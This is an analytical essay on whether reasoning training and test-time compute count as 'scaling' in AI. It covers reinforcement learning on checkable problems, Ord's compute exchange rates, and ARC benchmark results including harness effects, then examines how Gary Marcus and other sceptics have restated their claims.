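By 2022 researchers had noticed that large models do better on arithmetic and puzzles if the prompt gets them to write out their steps, which is called chain of thought. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it writes 500 tokens of working before a one-word answer, it does several hundred times as much calculation as it would by answering at once, and it can also read its intermediate results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says GPT-4 could use this technique productively, which led to today's reasoning models.

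The next stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass a set of tests. In one common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with its own working. The program checks only the final answers, scoring 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so the right attempts are 0.875 above average and the wrong ones 0.125 below. The learning algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to those margins. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

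If all 16 attempts fail, every margin is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, as Patel's Believer argued. The model also learns little from each attempt. Pretraining on a text of 10,000 tokens corrects the model's prediction of each token, while reinforcement learning on an attempt of the same length uses only one result for the whole attempt.

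When a customer asks the finished model a question, the model writes out its working before replying, often in thousands of tokens that the customer never sees. Developers can let it write for longer, or have it make several attempts and choose among them. Either method makes each answer cost more to compute without changing the model's parameters.

| Stage | New idea | What more computing power buys |
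|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None since the transformer that changed the basic method | Lower loss |
| Reinforcement learning | Applying an old method to a model's own written working | More attempts at more problems |
| Answering | Writing out the steps before the answer | Longer working, or more attempts at each question |

Reinforcement learning is decades old, and people were already prompting models to show their working. The discovery was that the two work very well together. This discovery was a smaller step than the transformer, but extra computing power could not produce these improvements until someone had made it.

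### From one scaling law to three

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 covered only pretraining. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two more curves, which showed the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rising with reinforcement learning compute in one and test-time compute in the other. Both were close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, although OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes.

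Others soon adopted the wider usage. In December Clark said that one now had to count computing power spent after training. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the CES trade show that there were three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and test time. Nvidia sells chips for all three. Altman's list of resources in February included the computing power used to run models. But when Sutskever declared the age of scaling over that November, he was using the word in something closer to its narrow sense, so he and Clark could have disagreed about whether scaling was continuing even if they agreed on every fact.

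The wide sense of "scaling", which includes reasoning training and test-time compute, is older than o1. Sutton's 2019 essay counted search as a method that scales, and a chess program uses test-time compute when it searches for a move. Amodei's list of ingredients also allowed reinforcement learning as a training goal. But in 2024 companies began to use the term "scaling law", which was respected because of results in pretraining, for curves with a much shorter record.

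### Chollet's case for a different paradigm

The best-known argument that reasoning models aren't just more scaling comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "objects fall to the bottom", and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little.

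According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet argues that models grew enormously without getting much better at these puzzles. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored only about 10 per cent, while people consistently score above 95. A specialised version of o3 reached about the human level. Chollet attributes the difference to "test-time adaptation", his term for methods that let a system change its own state to suit an unfamiliar problem. He includes chain-of-thought reasoning when a system uses it to search for a solution, in effect writing a new program for each puzzle. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) concludes that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization."

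Chollet used this distinction in a 2024 interview with Patel, before o1, so he didn't invent it to explain away o3. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* summarises the interview. The best system on ARC's hidden puzzles at the time scored 34 per cent. Its makers had pretrained a language model on millions of artificial puzzles and then fine-tuned it on each test puzzle's own examples. Patel offered it as evidence that language models could do ARC. Chollet replied that it worked because it kept learning during the test, which an ordinary language model doesn't do.

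o3 is a less clear case by that standard. As far as outsiders know, its parameters stay fixed while it works, and only the text it has written changes. Chollet has to count that text as a change in the system's state. This is reasonable, but it makes the line between the two paradigms less sharp than it looked in 2024.

Chollet's comparison is good evidence that scaling up pretraining alone, over the range OpenAI had tried, did little for this ability. But o3 is also a pretrained language model, and GPT-4.5 had no comparable reasoning training. To see what size contributes, one would need to give a small and a large base model the same reasoning training, and the scores Chollet cites don't include such a pair.

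Later results suggest that the first ARC test isn't a good measure of scale in any sense. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, that solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles of the harder second test, where GPT-4.5 had scored zero. Both systems were designed with such puzzles in mind, and their makers reported the scores themselves. The results support Chollet's view that the method matters, but they also show that a system can do well on ARC without being generally intelligent. Chollet made a compatible point in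 January 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, when he wrote that passing the first test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is little guide to how close a system is to a human.

### The case that it is still scaling

Advocates reply that the new methods behave like pretraining, because more computing power brings steady and fairly predictable gains. On OpenAI's o1 charts, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with about a hundred times more test-time compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with a hundred times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 extended the reinforcement learning trend, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

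The gains also appear outside mathematics competitions. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and that reasoning models seemed to be causing it. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its own index, which combines many benchmarks, to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90 per cent faster. OpenAI announced o1 five months later, so the timing only roughly fits that explanation.

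These curves can't continue in the same way for long, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, from the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer. A more basic problem is that a curve can show how far a method will go only after somebody has found it. The 2020 laws have no variable for the time a model spends working on a problem, so nobody could have used them to predict o1.

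Advocates have a stronger argument, that pretraining supplies the ability and reasoning training only brings it out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the many current methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. If so, GPT-4.5's poor ARC score shows only that nobody had yet trained it to use what it had learned, and scaling in the narrow sense deserves much of the credit for o3.

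Pachocki's evidence is a series of loss measurements on text that the models hadn't seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, so the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 to 40 per cent. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, OpenAI's open mathematical problems began to be solved one after another. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The series also doesn't show what the same base models would have done without reasoning training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

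### Ord's estimates of what each kind buys

If three kinds of spending all count as scaling, one can ask how much improvement each of them buys. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated this in October 2025, mainly from OpenAI's charts. He noticed that the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep as the line for test-time compute. Since both axes are logarithmic, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. In symbols:

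T = √R

Increasing reinforcement learning by a factor of R has the same effect as increasing test-time compute by a factor of about the square root of R. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore matches about three times as much test-time compute, and 10,000 times as much matches a hundred times as much. Ord checked this rule against later models, assuming that OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and for GPT-5 as for o3. In each case, the older model needed about three times as many tokens to match the newer one.

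Ord compared reinforcement learning and test-time compute with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step would take a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. By Ord's rule, it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Increasing reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies began with so little of it. If it accounts for 1 per cent of a model's training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 per cent. But in July 2025 Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, because it goes from two equal parts to eleven. Ord thought companies might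 manage one more cheap increase, after which they would depend mostly on test-time compute, which they pay for every time somebody uses the model. He described test-time compute as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

If scaling includes reasoning training and test-time compute, an advocate who says that scaling continues may mean either that pretraining is making the next model better at everything or that customers can now pay 30 times as much for a better answer.

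### Replies to Ord

Ord's exchange rates depend on a handful of charts, which come mostly from one company and omit the most useful numbers. He acknowledged that other companies' data are mostly confidential. The scores are also percentages, so the slope depends on which part of the range one measures.

One reader of Ord's series replied that somebody could have made the same argument in 2023, when pretraining seemed to be losing momentum, and that long trends usually consist of several shorter, overlapping ones. The reader also pointed out that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year, while better hardware adds a factor of 1.4. Together they give a tenfold gain about every 1.6 years without extra spending. Even at that rate, the millionfold increase Ord calculated would take nearly ten years, so this reply helps only if pretraining also continues or somebody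 finds another method.

Pretraining did continue. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining hadn't stalled.

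Between late 2022 and early 2026 the fitted line falls by less than 0.1, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. OpenAI's base models therefore seem to have improved little by this measure for nearly three years after GPT-4, including the period when Epoch's index sped up. The data support Ord's description of those years fairly well, but not his expectation that pretraining would bring little further improvement. However, OpenAI's own code is a narrow sample, and a model might do better on it partly because developers had trained it on more material of the same kind.

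Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. That explanation doesn't separate the contribution of research from that of computing power, so the faster fall isn't necessarily due to size.

### What share of late-2026 results scale can claim

ARC's third test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how hard it is to work out such shares. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, who can solve every game. To play, a model needs a harness, the program that connects it to the game and controls what information it keeps between turns.

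In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Neither training nor longer thinking explains the difference. On the combinations of game and reasoning level that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

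OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. It also used about a sixth as many tokens with those settings. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI trains its models to rely on that reasoning, so an advocate can fairly say that the better harness only let the model work as intended.

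TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. So about 55 of the 92 points came with the new model and 37 with the change of harness. The split could be different if the harness were changed first, because the better harness might have raised Sol's score by more or less than it raised Astra's. On the public games, it raised Sol's score by 25 points.

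Comparing Astra's reasoning-effort settings doesn't isolate the effect of test-time compute either. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, which fits the wide sense of scaling. But the maximum setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 against $38,000 for low effort, presumably because a model that reasons more at each step wastes fewer steps. With no reasoning effort, it scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at low effort, and cost almost $50,000. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even at no effort, which anyone who attributes Astra's result to longer reasoning has to explain.

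To explain the 55 points that came with the new model, OpenAI says only that Astra combines years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). Dividing the credit among these ingredients would require versions of Astra that each lacked one of them. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

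In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post from 30 November 2026, Ivanov compared many open-weight reasoning models to estimate how fast their scores on Epoch's index would have risen if the loss of their base models had stayed the same. The estimate was 52 per cent of the rate at which the best open models actually improved, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Roughly half the progress therefore seems to have come from something other than lower pretraining loss, mainly later training and longer reasoning at test time.

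Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of companies such as OpenAI. The result also separates stages of development, not the contributions of ideas and computing power. A lower pretraining loss may come from better data, and a gain in later training may come from a hundred times more attempts at the same problems. Advocates who use "scaling" in the narrow sense can claim at most the half that goes with lower loss, while those who use the wide sense can claim more, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

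### Telling clarification from retreat

Checking when a speaker first used "scaling" in the wide sense can settle many of these cases. If it was before narrow scaling ran into trouble, pointing to reasoning models later is a clarification. It is a retreat if the speaker began using the wide sense only afterwards and presents it as what the word had always meant.

Sutton passes this test, since he was writing about search in 2019. Clark used the wide sense only after the trouble had become public, but he was open about the change. Patel's friends at the laboratories are harder to classify. In the 2024 interview with Chollet, Patel said that even the most enthusiastic of them didn't believe "scale is all you need", but thought that scale mattered most and that the remaining pieces would be easy to add. This rebuts the charge that they promised AGI from size alone, but it doesn't show that they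 counted those pieces as scaling.

A speaker who adopts the wide sense of "scaling" also has to use it consistently. Someone who counts o3 as a success for scaling should also count what o3 costs to run, and shouldn't cite the long record of pretraining curves as evidence that test-time compute will keep improving performance.

A company may run into trouble with scaling before outsiders can tell. OpenAI published its o1 charts in September 2024, shortly before most of the reports that scaling had hit a wall, and this timing seems to help its defence against the motte-and-bailey charge. But its own measurements may have shown by then that its base models had hardly improved since GPT-4, and outsiders couldn't see those figures until November 2026.

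## The same charge turned on the critics

OpenAI's figures suggest that sceptics were partly right to say that bigger models no longer brought the old gains in the years after GPT-4. But sceptics can also promote a bold claim and defend a modest one. They might say that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has hit a wall, or that language models are a dead end, but defend only the claim that scale alone won't reach AGI.

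The critics' modest claim denies the advocates' bold one. The critics' bold claim, that scaling has hit a wall, comes close to denying the advocates' modest claim that larger models keep improving. Both modest claims can therefore be true while both bold ones are false, and cautious sceptics and advocates may have little to argue about.

Marcus is the easiest sceptic to test, because he has been describing and defending the same essay since 2022.

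### The essay and its title

Marcus's essay for the science magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), is much more careful than its title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that we were "perhaps" approaching a point of diminishing returns. He cited DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, which had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also argued that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding.

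Those passages are a small part of the essay, which is mostly about symbols, codes that stand for things and that a program manipulates by explicit rules, as in algebra or ordinary software. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted AI to do without symbols, while Marcus wanted systems that combine them with deep learning. Marcus pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

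Marcus made the modest claim in the original essay, where he wrote that no single approach would ever be enough on its own. But he also expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, and the essay's title is unhedged. He had made a similar claim in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, where he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall" and said he had anticipated this in 2012.

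### What Marcus later said it was about

In November 2023 Marcus wrote that he had "suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall". A reader objected in the comments that GPT-4 had come out a year after the essay and was a significant advance, so deep learning hadn't hit a wall in 2022. The reader found the "might be approaching" version easier to defend but rather weak, because it doesn't specify how far away the wall is. Marcus told the reader to go back to the original essay. He said the models had more memorised items to rely on but no robust solution to any of the problems he had listed. His reply fairly defends the essay's text but doesn't address its title.

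Four months later, Marcus graded the essay himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said "that's not really what the paper was about". He wrote that it was about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling wouldn't be enough. He marked nearly every statement he checked as still true or still open. One was "Maybe, but maybe not", his 2022 response to Altman's forecast that computers would soon read legal documents and give medical advice. He graded it "Pending/still true", although no outcome could have made it false.

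Marcus's later summaries of the essay mostly repeat this narrower account. He told the interviewer Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". In *Fortune*, he called the two paragraphs on the "serious holes" in the scaling argument central to the piece. In a May 2026 post on X, Marcus (2026) complained that many people misremember the essay. He said it was not about "AI's potential upper limits" but argued that scaling pure language models wouldn't reach AGI and that developers would need symbolic tools.

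That is a fair summary of much of the text. But "deep learning" in the title has become "pure" language models in the summaries, which changes what counts as a counterexample. A reasoning model such as o1 is a product of deep learning, so its success counts against the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, but is compatible with the narrower claim that pure scaling would fall short.

### Marcus and the four conditions

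Marcus asserted the bold claim in his title, at least as most readers would understand it. He also used the same words in 2023 to describe Altman's view. He doubted that many people had read the essay "except for the title", which weakens the defence that it should be judged by its more careful text. An advocate of scaling who promised AGI in a headline and hedged in the body would get little sympathy for that defence.

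He then answered the challenge from GPT-4 by pointing to the modest claim, which seems to meet the second condition. But that claim had been in the essay from the start, so he was entitled to point to it.

His record on the third condition is mixed. In March 2024 he said he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. In early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he admitted that he hadn't anticipated in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work. He also counted one more "huge advance" since 2022 and said he had been agnostic about how many there would be. These concessions are real but small. By May 2026 he was calling the substance of the essay "100% correct".

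He did return to bolder claims. In 2022 he wrote that the field was perhaps approaching diminishing returns, and he later announced in a post headed *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached them. In 2025, while GPT-5 was still late, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that "Scaling has run out (like I said it would)" and that language models "are not the way". If he meant pretraining, OpenAI's loss figures gave his claim some support at the time, but the faster improvement from early 2026 suggests that scaling hadn't run out in that sense either.

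The charge therefore fits Marcus better than Altman. The fit is still imperfect, because it depends on reading "hitting a wall" as a claim that progress was stopping. A fairer complaint is that Marcus chose a title stronger than his argument, then claimed the title was right when progress seemed slow and fell back on claiming credit for the weaker argument when it didn't.

Marcus's best defence is a sentence he wrote in May 2022 and quoted again in 2025. He wrote that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have", but that it still didn't really work despite immense investment. This was before ChatGPT or GPT-4 had made the title look wrong, and someone who thinks scaling may be the best method available doesn't think it is useless.

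That October Marcus was more specific. He predicted that scaling without fundamental innovation would not reach AGI, and he named three ways it might fail: developers might run out of data, they might run out of computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with scale. For the third, he cited a test of whether models understand "I wore gloves" as a "no" when someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6 per cent, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus thought that levelling off at about 80 per cent on even one such task might be "game over for scaling". A much higher score from size alone would have weakened that argument, but no result can contradict a claim that scaling will hit a wall at some unspecified point.

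### Limits that a stronger model had passed

In early 2025 a post on LessWrong accused Marcus of a different fault. He had found mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to his questions and concluded that the excitement about AGI was an example of "the madness of crowds". For example, when he asked for a table of every American state with its population, area and median income, it left out several states. According to the post, he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 without reasoning training.

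The post's author gave the same request to o1, which cost $20 a month, and got all fifty states. It also added a column for population density without apparent trouble. Marcus had then asked how many vowels were in the names of Canadian provinces. The author, who was running out of patience, asked o1 about the American states instead, and that worked too. This was a quick check, and the author expected some errors in the data.

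Even so, the criticism is sound. A test of the free model usefully shows what most users get, but it can't show the technology's limits when a stronger model is already on sale. Commenters disagreed about whether Marcus corrects himself when people politely point out mistakes. The author reported only that the two had discussed the post on Twitter and "smoothed things over a bit", so Marcus apparently replied but didn't necessarily retract anything.

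Around the same time, Marcus offered a partial defense in *Five ways*. He accepted that the new reasoning systems were better at coding and mathematics but denied that they were better across the board, as GPT-4 had been. That is a reason to doubt that o1 was close to AGI, but it doesn't justify testing GPT-4o.

### Vindication by hybrid systems

Marcus also says the most successful AI systems have proved him right because they are neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He was already making this argument in 2022, when he listed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and AlphaFold2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as hybrids. But the systems he has added since use symbols in very different ways.

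| System | Symbolic part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Tree search | Looks ahead through possible moves during play |
| AlphaFold2 | Hand-designed representation of molecules | Helps the network describe a structure in three dimensions |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Rules that score answers | Rewards right answers during training |
| Claude Code | Code interpreter and harness | Runs programs and manages the model's work |
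| GPT-6 Astra | Compact notes on a game | Records the state and rules the model has worked out |

R1 is the weakest example. Its rules check answers during training, and the finished model works without them. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, almost any system would qualify. Marcus wrote in 2022 that virtually all software works by stringing symbolic operations together. By that standard, even GPT-3, his main example of what deep learning couldn't do by itself, would be neurosymbolic because it ran inside ordinary software.

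Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a much better example. In 2022 Marcus said that symbolic systems do arithmetic more reliably than neural networks, and a model that writes a program for an interpreter to run is using symbols for that purpose. Its harness, the software around the model, is also enormous. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's code in March 2026, and university researchers estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out.

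That percentage doesn't measure how much of the intelligence is symbolic, because those lines don't include the model itself. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, compares them with the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Now the model supplies the knowledge, while the harness handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. In 2022, Marcus had hoped symbols would do more than this, including reasoning through complex scenarios.

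On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product "explicitly" builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He was referring to the shorthand notes that Astra wrote while playing the ARC games. But if a trained network learned to write those notes by itself, the result supports de Freitas at least as well, since he predicted in 2022 that large networks would create and manipulate symbols without help. Marcus acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how Astra works, so both sides should be slow to claim the result as support.

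### What could have counted against him

Marcus has been unusually specific about what would count as AGI. In January 2025, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he repeated his 2023 definition, an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had helped coin the term AGI, approved the definition at the time. He and Davis had also proposed concrete tests, such as explaining the plot twists in a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translating mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form. Because Marcus has kept to these tests, others can use them to prove him wrong about whether AGI has arrived.

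The tasks don't test Marcus's claim that hybrids are necessary. If a model with a code interpreter passed them all, he could say the interpreter proved him right. If it failed, he could say it needed more symbolic machinery. Only a large network trained by prediction alone, working without tools or search, could refute him by passing, and no company has much reason to hold back useful tools to settle the argument. Marcus could reply that companies add the tools because the models need them. That may be so, but a tool can be useful without being necessary. Removing the tools and measuring how much worse the system gets could teach us more, provided Marcus said beforehand how large a drop he expected.

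A 2026 essay he co-wrote also makes his standard for AGI less clear. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes, so behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system has the components of general intelligence. Taken literally, this would let a sceptic dismiss a system that passed all of Marcus's tests. Their own example suggests a milder reading. When language models judged the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, a difference in behaviour that a better test could detect.

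### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey as evidence that the field agrees with them. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). The result most people quote, given in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

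If everyone answered the question, that is about 360 people. The respondents were a particular group, since 67 per cent were academics, 19 per cent worked in companies and, as The Decoder reports, 53 per cent came from North America. But the main difficulty is that "scaling up" and "current approaches" each have a narrow and a wide meaning.

A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 from language models plus one new idea should answer "unlikely" if "scaling up" means only making existing systems bigger. She is then counted in the 76 per cent, although she is more optimistic than most advocates. If "current approaches" means everything researchers were using at the time, someone who answers "unlikely" doubts existing hybrids such as AlphaFold as well as language models, which is not what Marcus wants to show. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning models were "current", since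 these appeared while the panel was working, between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

On any of these readings, the survey is decent evidence that most respondents rejected the advocates' bold claim, but not that they considered language models a dead end. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* nevertheless reported that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The panel had 24 members. A researcher may also think that scaling is not enough to reach AGI without thinking that it is the wrong approach.

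The survey also fits poorly with Marcus's description of "scale is all you need" as the dominant view of those years. That view may have dominated investment, but three quarters of the respondents rejected a similar claim.

### Sceptics after the results of autumn 2026

Three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition and that "By conventional definitions, Astra still falls short", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He judged Astra against ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. On the day of the release, he had written that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that by 6 September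 he thought Astra might meet one or two. Critics ought to respond to new results this way, by using criteria fixed in advance and acknowledging when a system meets more of them.

In an interview on 7 November he made an accusation much closer to a motte-and-bailey charge. According to Infobae, he said that nobody just makes language models bigger any more, but that companies let the public think they do, partly out of pride and partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money. Amodei's remark that new methods don't matter very much gives him some support. But he was wrong to claim that nobody wants to admit the change. Clark explained it in 2024, and OpenAI has published a post on how two harness settings tripled a model's score.

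A week later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus wrote mainly about money. He allowed that "There is an argument that things are improving" but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Although this could look like another move to a safer claim, he had been warning about the industry's finances since August 2023, and companies can be unprofitable while their models steadily improve.

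LeCun has been blunter and more consistent. In July 2026 he explained why he had left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at his company AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) summarises his view of language models as "a dead end". Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the arithmetic behind one of his arguments. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, takes in about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes.

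The comparison makes a good case that text leaves out much of what children learn from. It doesn't show that language models are a dead end, because much of what the eye sees is repetitive and developers can also train models on video. But a motte-and-bailey charge against LeCun fails, because he has kept defending his bold claim instead of replacing it with a modest one. He said in October that he wasn't worried about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), but that is a separate question from whether language models can reach AGI.

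Journalists sometimes make sceptics look more stubborn than they are. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet quoted Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet, not Chollet, then added that no language model had come close to succeeding on Chollet's ARC benchmark, a claim that Astra's scores had made hard to defend.

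In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, sceptics will find it difficult to keep saying that systems like Claude only recombine known techniques, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues said of earlier results. But Lean is a symbolic tool, so Marcus could count the proof as a success for hybrid systems.

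### Whether the critics' record is different

The critics seem to have argued in much the same way as the advocates. De Freitas announced that the game was over and then qualified the claim, and Marcus did much the same when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus counts the use of a code interpreter as a success for symbolic methods, while Aschenbrenner counts a new algorithm as additional computing power, and in both cases it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory. Each side also remembers its own qualifications better than the other side's.

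The stakes do differ. Altman and Amodei raise far more money for their companies on their claims about the future than any sceptic does. Sceptics have financial interests too, since LeCun has a company built on the alternative and Marcus ended his 2025 post on the end of scaling by inviting serious investors to get in touch. But an investor who believed Marcus's title in 2022 would mostly have missed out on gains, whereas one who believes a promise of AGI may help pay for a data centre.

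The sceptics' modest claim is also easier to defend. It stays unrefuted as long as AGI hasn't arrived, and if AGI does arrive from a system with reasoning training and tools, a sceptic can still say that scale alone didn't produce it. So the claim is likely to be true, but Marcus deserves less credit for being right about it than he takes.
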